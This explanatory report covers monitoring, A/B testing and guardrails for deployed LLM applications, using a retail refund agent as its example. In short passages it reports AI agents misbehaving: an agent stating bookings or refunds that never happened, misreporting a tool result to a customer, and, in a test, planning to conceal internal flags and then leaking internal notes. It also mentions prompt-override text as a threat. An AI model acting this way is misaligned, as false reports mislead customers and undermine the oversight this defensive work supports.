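# Runtime monitoring, A/B testing and guardrails for deployed large language model applications

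## What happens when a deployed application answers a request, and where can it be checked?

A large language model is a program that continues a passage of text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies turn these models into products by adding ordinary software that assembles the model's input, reads its output, and shows that output to someone or acts on it. The deployer is the company that runs the product, whether or not it made the model. A vendor is a company that sells the model, the product or the tools for supervising it.

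Once the product is live, the deployer monitors traffic to see how it behaves, runs A/B tests to find out whether each change improves it, and uses guardrails to stop some outputs and actions before they do harm. An A/B test randomly assigns users to the current version or a changed one. Guardrails are checks that run while the application is working and can block, change or hold back an input, an output or an action.

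Air Canada's website chatbot produced an early and much-discussed failure in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked it about bereavement fares. The chatbot suggested that he could apply for the reduced fare retroactively, which the airline did not allow, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that the chatbot gave a 90-day deadline for applying. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Air Canada admitted that the answer was misleading but argued that the chatbot's message linked to the correct information. The tribunal found that the airline "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate", CTV News reported, and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages. ChatGPT also came out in November 2022, so this chatbot may well not have run on a large language model. Applications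 that do run on one can fail in the same way, though, and nothing in the reported facts suggests that any software broke, since the chatbot answered and its link went to the right page.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer tells an online retailer's assistant that her headset arrived broken and she wants a refund. Engineers call this kind of assistant an agent because it can look up orders and issue refunds itself.

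Before her message arrives, the deployer has written a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places ahead of every conversation, such as "refund only faulty goods, and never more than $100". These instructions can be out of date or contradict each other, and well-meant additions to a prompt can make a model perform worse. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) gave small open models 30 test cases that called for answers with citations from supplied documents. Adding generic rules to the user's part of the prompt cut the number of cases one model passed from 26 to 9. Thirty cases on a small model are too few to show how often this happens, but the result is reason enough to test every edit before release.

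A prompt also can't enforce a spending limit, so a limit that must hold should be enforced in code. When Microsoft introduced its Agent Control Specification (an open format for defining checks on agents), it pointed out that an instruction in a prompt is in the same stream of text as the customer's words, the retrieved documents and possibly an attacker's text.

The customer's message may contain card details, abuse, or text crafted to override the system prompt. A classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, can scan the message before the main model receives it.

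The application then searches the retailer's help pages and order records and adds what it finds to the prompt. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The search may return last year's refund policy, the policy for another product, or nothing. A check here can test each document's date and relevance and look for instructions hidden in it. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and trade sources, stresses that retrieval needs its own score. Without one, nobody can tell whether a poor answer came from a missing document or from a model that misread a good one.

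The software then sends the whole text to the model. The model returns either a reply or a request to run a tool, which is a function in the deployer's systems such as an order lookup or a refund. The model may pick the wrong procedure. In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) screened past conversations of the customer service agent at Keeta, the food-delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan, for typical defects. One defect they screened for was applying the missing-item procedure when a whole order had failed to arrive. A check at this point examines the model's response before any other software acts on it.

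A mistake at the refund step can lose money, but this is also the step where ordinary code can check the most. *trajectory-judge* (2026) sets eight rules for a refund agent. The agent must verify the customer's identity, look up the order, read the policy for that item, confirm eligibility before moving money, refund exactly the authorised amount, and escalate when the customer is not eligible. The other two rules cover where its arguments come from and what its reply may assert. Code that runs before the refund function can test several of these rules without interpreting language, such as whether the identity check has run and whether the amount matches. In the deployed workflow in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026), retrieval and rules supply evidence, the model selects from it, and Python code enforces the hard limits, including the rules for handing a customer to a person. After the tool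 runs, another check can inspect the result for errors or hostile text before it goes back to the model.

The last step is the reply, which can be false about the world or about the application's own actions. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent writes "Your flight has been booked", but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. Jiang and colleagues apply the same rule in their simulator, where a refund exists only if a validated refund action ran. A check on the reply can therefore compare every claimed action with the record of tool calls, and every factual claim with what the tools returned. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, the tool returned only "not picked up", but the agent told the customer that the food was still being prepared.

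An accurate reply can still disclose information that should stay internal. In a test from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a refund agent generated a plan to keep internal flags from the customer, then wrote her a reply that mentioned internal notes about past refund behaviour. A filter on outgoing text is the last place to catch such a disclosure before the customer sees it.

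Microsoft's specification has eight places for a check: at startup, on the input, before and after a model call, before and after a tool call, on the output, and at shutdown. At each one, the policy can allow, warn, deny or escalate. Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, offers four: user input, tool call, tool response and output. According to its documentation, a guardrail assigned to an agent completely replaces the one on the underlying model, so if the agent's configuration omits tool calls, nothing scans them.

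How much of the path to check is debatable. For refunds, grading only the result seems wrong, or at least incomplete, because a refund of the right amount to a customer whose identity the agent never verified leaves the database looking the same as it would after a correct run. Anthropic advises that it is often better to grade what an agent produced than the steps it took, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. However, its own sample test for a refund requires the identity check.

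### Why uptime and error rates are not enough

Operations teams traditionally watch response time, availability and error rates. Naveed and colleagues explain that these measures miss silent failures, in which a system stays available and returns technically valid responses while their relevance or safety deteriorates. For example, *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that on 9 June 2026 a Munich court held Google liable for search summaries that tied two publishers to scams, drawing connections that appeared in none of the cited sources. A server log would normally record such summaries as successes. The evidence for methods of catching silent failures is thin. Of 78 sources in the review that present a monitoring approach or tool, nine evaluate it in live production and 45 offer no formal evaluation.

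Conventional tests also rely on the same input giving the same output. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Answers can still vary at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that an open model gave 80 different answers when sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

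The cause is that computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the sums inside the model. When two tokens are almost equally probable, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, a difference in the last digit can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the text depends on that token. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was. Answers can still vary when requests are sent one at a time. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) traces further differences to caching, the reuse of earlier computation, and cites a measurement in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark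 scores by up to 16.6 points.

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that all 1,000 answers matched. In a speed test on a smaller model, the repeatable version took 42 seconds and the standard one took 26. *LLM-42* (2026) found that throughput fell by 56% when a single request in a batch required a repeatable answer, and suggests that this may be why the technique is largely confined to debugging and verification. Repeatability would be of limited help to the retailer anyway, since customers phrase the same question in different ways and an answer can be the same every time and still be false. Because answers can vary, one pass on a test proves little. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task has only about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding three times out of three.

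An application's inputs and behaviour also change over time, which is called drift. This sometimes happens with no action by the deployer. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that a provider may put a new version of a model behind an unchanged name. Staff also replace documents. At Keeta, the owners of each procedure revise it on their own schedule, and an action that was correct under one version may be an error under the next. Results also shift when engineers repair the client software around the model, and users bring questions that nobody anticipated.

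Because so many parts can change, confirming a failure does not show what to fix. Jiang and colleagues sort failures by cause: the model, the written procedure or prompt, the tools and routing software, the inspection process, or the infrastructure. Where feasible, they replay the conversation and vary one component at a time. They worry that retraining the model on a failure caused by a broken tool would teach it to work around the tool.

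### Observing, intervening and comparing

Offline evaluation runs the application on a fixed set of cases before release, and online evaluation scores real traffic afterwards. Commey treats them as complementary, with offline tests catching known failures and online evaluation finding new ones. According to Anthropic's comparison of methods, offline tests create false confidence if they do not resemble real use, and problems found through monitoring have already reached users.

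The same software can be used for monitoring, as a guardrail, or in an A/B test. For example, a deployer might use an LLM judge (a language model instructed to grade another's output) to check whether the retrieved documents support a reply. If the check scores replies an hour after customers receive them, it is monitoring. If it runs before delivery and withholds replies that fail, it is a guardrail. It provides the measure for an A/B test if the deployer gives a random half of its customers a new prompt and compares the share of unsupported replies in the two halves. For models, Foundry offers part of this choice as a setting, "annotate" or "annotate and block".

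Experimenters also use "guardrail" to mean a metric that must not get worse even if the main metric improves. For example, a team might test a new prompt meant to raise the share of complaints that the assistant resolves without human help, and decide beforehand to drop the prompt if the rate of wrongful refunds increases. That rate is a guardrail metric, and tracking it doesn't block any individual refund. Not every release rule has a guardrail metric. Keeta's offline score averages accuracy in simulation with the share of conversations free of confirmed faults, so a gain on one can outweigh a small loss on the other.

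### Counting right and wrong flags

Any check will flag some sound replies and pass some faulty ones. Here are invented counts for a check on 10,000 replies, of which 200 are faulty.

| | Faulty reply | Sound reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 (true positives) | 490 (false positives) | 650 |
| Not flagged | 40 (false negatives) | 9,310 (true negatives) | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

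Recall is the share of faulty replies that the check catches, here 160/200, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of sound replies that it flags, here 490/9,800, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are faulty, here 160/650, or about 25%. About three in four flagged replies are therefore sound, despite the 5% false positive rate, because sound replies are so much more common than faulty ones.

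Precision also depends on how common faults are. If only 20 of the 10,000 replies were faulty, the same check would catch 16 and wrongly flag 499, so precision would drop to about 3%. Even a check with high recall misses some faults. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the vendor FlowX.AI, notes that a judge that catches 95% of unsupported answers still passes one in twenty, which it estimates at thousands a month in a busy insurance claims system.

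On live traffic, the deployer sees the 650 flags but can't directly see the 40 misses. To find them, the deployer would have to read unflagged replies, and a random sample of 500 would contain about two misses. Jiang and colleagues therefore describe their rate of confirmed faults as a lower bound.

### The order of release

A cautious release goes through these stages:

1. Offline tests on a fixed set of cases.
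2. Shadow mode, in which the new version runs on live traffic but its decisions do not affect users.
3. A canary release, which gives the change to a small share of traffic and withdraws it if the measures worsen.
4. An A/B test, with enough users to estimate how much better or worse the change is.
5. Full release.
6. Continued monitoring, since drift does not stop at launch.

Statsig, a vendor of experimentation tools, places shadow tests just after offline tests, where they can grade a candidate without risk to users. If the candidate is an agent, the shadow copy must not be able to issue a real refund. Shadow tests are also poorly suited to long conversations, because the customer never sees the shadow copy's reply and so can't respond to it.

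Canaries and A/B tests both divide live traffic, and companies often merge them, but they serve different purposes. A few per cent of traffic may be enough for a canary to reveal that a change has broken something, but far too little for an A/B test to detect a modest improvement. Răduță and colleagues describe a process in which a candidate must first beat the current version in an offline test by a statistically significant margin. It then enters a canary with about ten per cent of traffic and automatic rollback. At Keeta, a candidate first runs through 559 simulated cases, and an inspection process looks for faults in the resulting conversations. It then serves part of the live traffic alongside the established model, with user satisfaction as the main measure. A person must approve the final switch, and the previous version remains available as a fallback.

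## What does a company record while the application runs, and when does it raise an alarm?

Once a version is live, the deployer must choose how much of each request to store, which replies to examine closely, and which changes to alert an engineer about. Monitoring relies on the trace, the stored record of everything one request caused.

### What a trace contains

A trace consists of spans. Each span records one operation, such as a model call or a search, with its start and end times and some labelled details. Here is an invented trace of the headset refund on a day when the payment service is slow.

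| Span | Parent | Operation | Some of the details stored | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | invoke_agent | agent version, conversation ID | 7.2 s |
| 2 | 1 | retrieval | three help pages found | 0.3 s |
| 3 | 1 | chat | model name, 2,900 tokens in, 70 out | 1.6 s |
| 4 | 1 | execute_tool: verify customer | passed | 0.1 s |
| 5 | 1 | execute_tool: look up order | headset, $89 | 0.2 s |
| 6 | 1 | chat | 3,200 tokens in, 40 out | 1.3 s |
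| 7 | 1 | execute_tool: issue refund | $89, succeeded | 2.5 s |
| 8 | 7 | request to payment service | timed out | 2.0 s |
| 9 | 7 | repeated request | accepted | 0.5 s |
| 10 | 1 | chat | 3,300 tokens in, 80 out | 1.2 s |

All ten spans have the same trace ID. Each also has its own ID and the ID of its parent, the operation that started it, so a viewing tool can draw the request as a tree. An engineer can see that the customer spent two of her seven seconds waiting for a payment request that failed.

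That failed request is also the worrying row, because the payment service may have issued the refund before the connection dropped, in which case the customer has received $178. The trace shows only that no response arrived, so the deployer has to check the payment ledger.

If the customer writes again, her message starts a new trace, and a conversation ID links the two traces. The operation names in the table come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for such data. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* calls for a conversation ID only where the software has one available. Honeycomb, a vendor of monitoring tools, requires the ID on every span of a conversation. The stricter rule seems right for customer service, because without the ID nobody can tell that a customer asked the same question three times.

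The same conventions have separate fields for the model the application requested and the model that answered. Comparing the two can reveal that a provider has switched versions, if the provider reports the exact version.

These conventions are still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, where they have "Development" status, and that they had no official release as of 21 August. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, so a chart that reads only the old field would miss requests recorded after an upgrade. OpenTelemetry's guidance is that existing recording libraries should keep using their old version of the conventions unless the deployer opts in to the new one. This avoids sudden breaks, but a company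 with several libraries may end up with two sets of field names in one database.

OpenTelemetry version 1.38 added a standard way to attach a score to a trace, but it doesn't calculate the score. A trace covers only the steps that the surrounding software reports, and Wang notes that its spans don't expose a model's private reasoning.

### How much of the conversation to keep

A deployer that follows OpenTelemetry's defaults stores timings and token counts but not message text or system prompts. Those fields are opt-in, and the documentation warns that messages are likely to contain personal data. But without the text, nobody can check later whether a reply was true.

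Deleting names and card numbers from logs only partly protects users' privacy. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, cites a warning that timestamps and activity details could help a third party identify users even when their IDs reveal nothing about them. It also cites a study in which software for detecting personal data mostly missed sensitive material in sexually explicit stories. Sharing logs is harder still, because a company may need consent before it can legally pass on personal data, and its privacy commitments to business customers may rule out sharing altogether.

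Wang advises deployers to write a policy before they start storing content. It should cover which environments may capture full text, what to filter out, where the data may go, how long to keep it and who can retrieve it. A deployer could score each reply within minutes, keep the scores, and delete the text except for a small random sample and any conversation under investigation. But it then couldn't run a new check on most earlier replies.

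### What the signals can reveal

Latency, errors and cost are easy to collect and available immediately, but language models need a few extra measures. Customers notice the wait for the first words as well as the total time, so current conventions include a separate measure of the time to the first piece of output. Cost depends more on the number of tokens than on the number of requests, so a few calls with very long inputs can cost more than many short ones. A sudden rise in tokens per request may mean that an agent is stuck in a loop.

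User behaviour includes ratings, retries, rephrased questions, abandoned conversations and requests for a person. Few customers leave ratings, and those who do are not typical. A participant in one of Rao and colleagues' workshops said that people tend to ignore automatic surveys unless they are unhappy. Retries and abandonment don't require customers to fill in a form, but they are ambiguous, since a customer who leaves after one reply may have found her answer or given up.

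Scores for the content itself come from rules, classifiers, human reviewers or LLM judges, whose own mistakes limit what the scores can show.

For agents, the deployer also needs to track tool calls and their effects. Naveed and colleagues point out that an agent's final reply may not show loops, unnecessary calls, invalid arguments or half-finished tasks. The effects show up in other systems, so the retailer could catch the double payment with a nightly job that matches every refund in the ledger with a tool call, and every promised refund with a ledger entry.

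A silent failure can leave most of these signals unchanged. Suppose the search starts returning last year's refund policy, which allowed 60 days instead of 30. Latency and cost stay the same. Customers rate the replies highly because the old policy gives them more time. A judge that compares each reply with the retrieved document passes it because the two match. The deployer would find the fault only by checking the document's date or by noticing refunds in the ledger for orders more than 30 days old.

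### Which replies to examine

Checks in ordinary code, such as the refund limit, can run on every request at almost no cost. LLM judges and human reviewers cost more, so a deployer with heavy traffic will usually apply them to a sample of requests.

*AURA* (Kim, Narain and Nemirovsky, 2026), a paper from Disney, describes using LLM judges to look for poor recommendations on two streaming platforms. Judging 96,801 sessions on one platform cost $321, or about a third of a cent each. At that price, judging a million sessions a day would cost about $1.2 million a year. Human review costs far more, since reading 500 replies at two minutes each takes nearly 17 hours, a day's work for at least two reviewers.

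A random sample of replies estimates how often the application fails overall, but it may contain very few of the replies that matter most. If 2% of replies are about refunds, a random sample of 500 will include about ten of them.

A stratified sample fixes this by taking a set number from each group. Suppose reviewers read 250 refund replies and find 10 faults (4%), then read 250 other replies and find one (0.4%). The raw fault rate of 2.2% (11 in 500) is far too high, because refunds are half of the sample but only 2% of the traffic. Weighting each group by its share of traffic gives 0.02 × 4% + 0.98 × 0.4%, or about 0.47%.

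With a risk-targeted sample, reviewers read the replies most likely to be bad, such as those in conversations where the customer asked to speak to a person. This should find the most faults per hour of reading. It can't show how common faults are overall, because the sample leaves out replies that don't look suspicious, and it tends to miss kinds of failure that nobody thought to target.

The Disney system can combine all of these methods. Engineers write queries for known problems, such as unsuitable titles on children's profiles, and AI agents propose further groups of sessions to inspect. The system then analyses in depth only the categories of failure above a certain size, except for safety-critical categories, which it analyses whatever their size. This exception is sensible because a serious failure may be rare.

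Kim and colleagues also warn against comparing flag rates between judges. Their judges flagged 19.5% of sessions on one platform and 4.1% on the other, but the judges' prompts differed and the team revised one of them partway through. Even within a single application, editing the judge's prompt may make the reported fault rate jump when the replies are no worse.

The deployer also has to decide when the software selects which traces to keep. If it selects at the start of a request, it can use only the information available then, such as the operation and the model, and not whether the refund will time out. To keep the trace of every failed request, the software has to hold each trace until the request ends.

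### How long a rare fault can stay hidden

Suppose 1 reply in 2,000 is faulty and reviewers read 500 random replies a day. Each reply has a 0.9995 chance of being sound, so the chance that all 500 are sound is 0.9995⁵⁰⁰, or about 78%. The reviewers have only about a 22% chance of seeing a fault on a given day.

Suppose one reply in 2,000 is faulty and reviewers read about 500 replies a day. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one faulty reply, they must read n replies, where 0.9995ⁿ = 0.05. This gives n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9995, or about 5,990 replies, which takes 12 days. If the application sends 100,000 replies a day, it will have sent about 600 faulty ones by then. The calculation assumes that faults are independent and that reviewers recognise every one. If they recognise only four in five, the wait rises to 15 days.

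Detecting a change in the fault rate is harder than finding one example. The reviewers should see about three faults in 12 days, or about six if the rate doubles. But even at the old rate, about 8% of 12-day periods would have six or more faults by chance, so six faults are weak evidence of a change. Random review is too slow to be the main defence against rare and serious faults, and the deployer needs targeted samples or a check on every request.

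### Drift

Drift detection looks for shifts in data that the deployer can collect on all traffic. It compares the distribution of inputs or outputs in a recent period with a reference period that the deployer considers normal. One measure, which Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, apply to language models, is the total variation distance. If p₁ to p_K are the shares of K categories in the reference period, and q₁ to q_K are their shares now, then

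D = ½ (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |p_K − q_K|)

D is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they share no category. Suppose order-status questions fall from 50% to 40% of the retailer's messages, refund questions rise from 20% to 35%, product questions fall from 20% to 15%, and everything else stays at 10%. Then D = ½ (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.05 + 0) = 0.15, so 15% of the messages would have to change category to restore the old mix.

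That shift may not be a fault. Refund questions may rise after Christmas, and the application may handle them well. Tracking shifts can also miss faults, since the outdated refund policy could mislead customers for weeks while the mix of topics they ask about stays the same.

Garcia-Lorite and Merino send a model the same prompt many times and study the distribution of its answers. A company that did this regularly with a fixed set of prompts could tell changes in the application from changes in customers' questions, because any shift beyond chance variation would come from the application, its documents or its model. The method needs many paid calls, and someone has to group answers that differ only in wording, which adds another source of error. Garcia-Lorite and Merino grouped the answers by hand.

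Both small and large samples can lead to needless alarms. With the retailer's four categories and only 200 messages a day, chance alone produces an average distance of about 0.045 from the reference. A standard significance test on a million messages in each period would detect a shift from 50.0% to 50.2%, which is too small to require action.

Naveed and colleagues found that shifts in inputs and outputs are among the properties that existing methods monitor most often. Only two of their 94 sources cover concept drift, in which the right answer to the same question changes. For the retailer, a new refund policy causes concept drift, which is arguably the kind of drift that matters most. It is also the hardest to monitor automatically, because the inputs and outputs can look the same as before, so someone has to know that the right answer has changed.

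### When to raise an alarm

An alert rule needs a measure, a threshold, a period of time and someone to respond. The retailer might use rules like these:

| Signal | Replies covered | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Refund over the limit or without an identity check | All | Any single case, immediately |
| Failed tool calls | All | Above 2% for two hours in a row |
| Cost per conversation | All | 50% above the same weekday last month |
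| Claims that the documents do not support, according to an LLM judge | 2%, at random | A daily rise larger than chance would explain |
| Mix of topics | All | Distance above 0.10; review on the next working day |

The difficulty is false alarms. If software tests 40 measures every hour, and each test has a 1% chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong, the team can expect 40 × 24 × 0.01, or nearly ten, false alarms a day. Engineers who receive that many soon stop taking them seriously and may ignore a real one, a problem known as alarm fatigue.

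Requiring two bad hours in a row would cut the false alarms to about one every ten days, but it would delay each alarm by an hour. That figure assumes that one hour's noise is unrelated to the next. A busy afternoon can disturb several hours together, so the actual improvement would be smaller. One real failure can also set off many alerts. If the search breaks, unsupported claims, repeated questions and requests for a person may all rise, and the engineer needs only one message about the failure.

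Problems with thresholds or the quality of alerts are a common complaint, reported by 15 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review. The review counts 19 sources that offer some remedy, but still lists repeated alerts, false positives and several alerts for one failure as unsolved. Rao and colleagues record a more basic problem from their workshops, that teams may have no plan for what to do once an anomaly appears. The retailer could agree on responses in advance, such as withdrawing the latest change or sending all refunds to a person for approval.

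### What is known about practice

Rao and colleagues' report, which NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4, draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops in April and May 2025. The workshops drew 33 federal staff, 26 outside specialists and 157 participants from NIST's AI consortium. The report divides monitoring into six categories:

- Functionality: does the system still work as intended?
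- Operations: does it provide a consistent service?
- Human factors: is it transparent to people, and are its outputs of high quality?
- Security: is it safe from attack and misuse?
- Compliance: does it follow the relevant laws and rules?
- Large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, while security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors.

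Monitoring is difficult partly because logs are often scattered across many systems, and staff may use AI services through personal accounts that the company can't monitor. Even with complete logs, a company may lack ground truth, meaning a trusted set of correct answers to compare outputs with. Correct answers may arrive late, be expensive to produce, or never become available. Participants also complained about the expense of monitoring, especially for long agent tasks, the shortage of qualified staff, the lack of trusted standards, and the difficulty of inspecting logs while protecting privacy. NIST staff recorded these views in notes, which are a good guide to what can go wrong but don't show how common each problem is.

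Naveed and colleagues' November 2026 review found that the most widely covered monitoring methods across all types of machine learning are thresholds, code that records signals, automatic alerts and dashboards. For older predictive models, detection relies mainly on statistical comparisons and fixed rules. For generative AI, LLM judges are prominent, and people investigate by reading logs and traces. The review divides a system into five layers (data preparation, the model, the agent, the servers and the business application). None of its sources covers monitoring of all five, and only eight cover four.

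These are counts of sources, and 39 of the 94 sources are websites for monitoring tools. The counts show what vendors offer and researchers study, which may be quite different from what companies do. They can't show what share of companies monitor their outputs.

In these sources, detection and alerting are mostly automatic, while people still choose the metrics and investigate the causes of problems. Investigation seems to be the hardest part, since the most common complaint, in 31 sources, is that it is difficult to trace a fault to one component. The next most common, in 30 sources, is missing skills and unclear responsibility for monitoring.

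## How are outputs scored when no one has the right answer?

Suppose the retailer wants to know what share of its assistant's replies are faulty. Nobody has written a correct reply to each customer's message, so the retailer has nothing to compare most replies with. It can still check parts of a reply with code, compare the reply's claims with documents, or ask experts, a language model or the customers to rate it. These methods are listed roughly from most to least certain, but the most certain ones cover the fewest kinds of fault.

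### What code can check

Code can test whether a reply has the required format, whether the order number it cites exists, and whether the items on an invoice add up to the total. Răduță and colleagues also check where a number came from, because a number can be in the document and still be the wrong one. They score an amount higher if it appears beside a label such as "Amount Due:" than if it appears elsewhere.

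Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, ran six document tasks from financial services on four models and used code to test whether each passage the models quoted appeared in the source. In the two tasks that used real company filings, about 93% and 92% of the quoted passages appeared in the source. The test detects invented quotations, but it doesn't show whether a real quotation supports the claim attached to it.

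Code checks can also be wrong. In Ahuja's first version, a fifth of the apparent citation failures were errors from converting the filings to another format. One answer key wrongly listed a client as meeting size thresholds, so the code marked two models' correct answers as wrong and gave full marks to a third model that made the same mistake. Every automatic check passed, and Ahuja found the error only because the result looked implausible.

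### Comparing each claim with a source

A grounding check tests whether the documents and tool results behind a reply support it. It usually has four steps:

1. Split the reply into claims that a checker can test separately, keeping qualifiers such as dates and conditions.
2. Collect the evidence from the trace. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of financial agents, accepts retrieved text, tool results and calculations from them, but not the agent's own reasoning.
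3. For each claim, ask a model whether the evidence supports it, contradicts it or does not address it.
4. Combine the results, for example by failing any reply that contains a contradicted claim.

Here is how the check might treat an invented reply about the headset.

| Claim in the reply | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The headset arrived on 3 March | Order record: delivered 3 March | Supported |
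| The assistant has refunded $89 | Refund tool: $89, succeeded | Supported |
| The money will arrive within two days | Refund policy: five to ten working days | Contradicted |
| The headset has a two-year warranty | Nothing retrieved about warranties | Unsupported |

Splitting the text helps because a checker can easily miss one wrong detail in a long, mostly accurate passage. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested a checker that their company sells. It caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims in summaries of news articles, while one of its component models caught 21 when it judged each summary whole.

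Even the best checkers make many mistakes. Over 11 datasets, Hobbs and Hinson's system passed an average of 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones, about level with the best published results. If 5% of an application's claims were unsupported, a checker with those rates would flag about 21% of all claims, and about four in five of its flags would be wrong. Some of the wrong flags from Hobbs and Hinson's system occurred because it was too strict, for example when it rejected a fair paraphrase.

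A claim can also be supported but false, like a reply based on last year's refund policy. The warranty claim in the table is unsupported but may be true. *AgenticFinBench* therefore has a second stage, which looks for outside evidence on claims that the trace doesn't support. Between 43% and 91% of the claims that would otherwise have counted as hallucinations were true. For a customer service assistant, it still seems reasonable to flag unsupported claims that are true, because an assistant that guesses correctly about one warranty may be wrong about the next.

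### Expert reviewers

Experts can judge whether a reply answers the question, gives sensible advice and includes everything important, but they often disagree. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) asked language researchers which of two answers was better. The two reviewers whose labels the team kept agreed on 266 of 400 pairs (66.5%).

Some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two reviewers, removes the part expected by chance:

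κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement between reviewers and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Awuni and colleagues' reviewers had a kappa of 0.48. Correcting for chance matters most when faults are rare. Two reviewers who each passed 95% of replies at random would agree on 90.5% of them, so reviewers with that pass rate who agreed on 92% would have a kappa of only 0.16.

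Written instructions can improve agreement between graders. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) needed grades for how serious it was to leave a given fact out of a medical note. Two models grading without guidance agreed with a kappa of 0.18, and two models with a written rubric reached 0.66. The second pair graded different facts, so the rubric may not explain all of the improvement. Two clinicians who regraded samples with the rubric matched 25 of 32 existing grades exactly and were never more than one grade away.

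Experts also miss errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. Fox's team also audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public datasets. Researchers often use these notes as answer keys, but the team found at least one material discrepancy with the consultation transcript in every note.

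Experts also can't read everything a large system produces. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix system that produced hundreds of thousands of short explanations a week of why it recommended a title. Reading 200,000 explanations a week at two minutes each would take about 170 full-time reviewers.

### How to build an LLM judge

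An LLM judge is mostly a prompt. It contains the criteria, the reply, any source material, sometimes a few graded examples, and instructions for the form of the verdict. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, distinguish three forms:

- **Pairwise choice:** the judge picks the better of two answers. This suits a comparison of two versions, but both answers may be bad.
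- **Single score:** the judge rates one answer on a scale, such as 0 to 10. Someone then has to decide which scores are acceptable.
- **Rubric:** the judge answers yes or no to specific questions, such as "Does the reply give the current refund deadline?"

A rubric is usually the most useful scoring method for monitoring because it gives a failure rate for each criterion and shows engineers what went wrong.

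Netflix built one judge for each of three criteria that every explanation had to meet. Staff labelled about 900 examples and wrote a reason for each failure. A second model then revised each judge's rubric wherever that judge disagreed with a person. It did this even when both rejected an explanation but for different reasons, because the application used the reasons to rewrite rejected explanations. Netflix left failures at about 54% of the examples, far above their share of real output, to have enough to learn from. The judges' accuracy on this set therefore doesn't give the fault rate on live traffic.

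Judges can agree closely with people when the task is narrow. Kong and colleagues used another model to decide whether the judge and a person had given the same reason for rejecting an explanation, and this model matched trained raters on 98.6% of 300 pairs. Judges are also cheap and fast. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026), five 2026 language models cost $0.31 to $7.28 per 1,000 judgements and took three to six seconds per judgement. Typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text, cost $0.02 to $0.20 per 1,000.

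Broader tasks give weaker results, and raw agreement can hide this. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found that 85% agreement with people on a popular set of chat answers corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. With two equally common answers, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, so the lower figure is probably due in part to ties, which the 85% excludes. Judges' rankings also depended heavily on the test. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on the chat answers but 20th on harder questions with objectively correct answers, so a public ranking is a poor way to choose a judge for refund replies.

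### Position, length, tone and family

Position bias is a tendency to choose an answer because it comes first or second. It was severe in older judges and is now small in the best ones. Lukassen and colleagues swapped the order of two answers and counted how many verdicts changed, beyond those that changed when they sent the same prompt again. Swapping changed an extra 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 for two older judges, and at most 6 for the five from 2026. All eight decision models they tested still had the bias. Awuni and colleagues' panel of older open models also had it, and reversed 55.4% of its verdicts when the answers changed places. Running each comparison in both orders and counting a reversal as a tie removes most of the bias, but it doubles the number of comparisons and discards any real preference in the reversed pairs.

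Repeating a test won't expose position bias. Two of the judges in Norman and colleagues' study gave almost the same verdicts every time but still had a strong bias.

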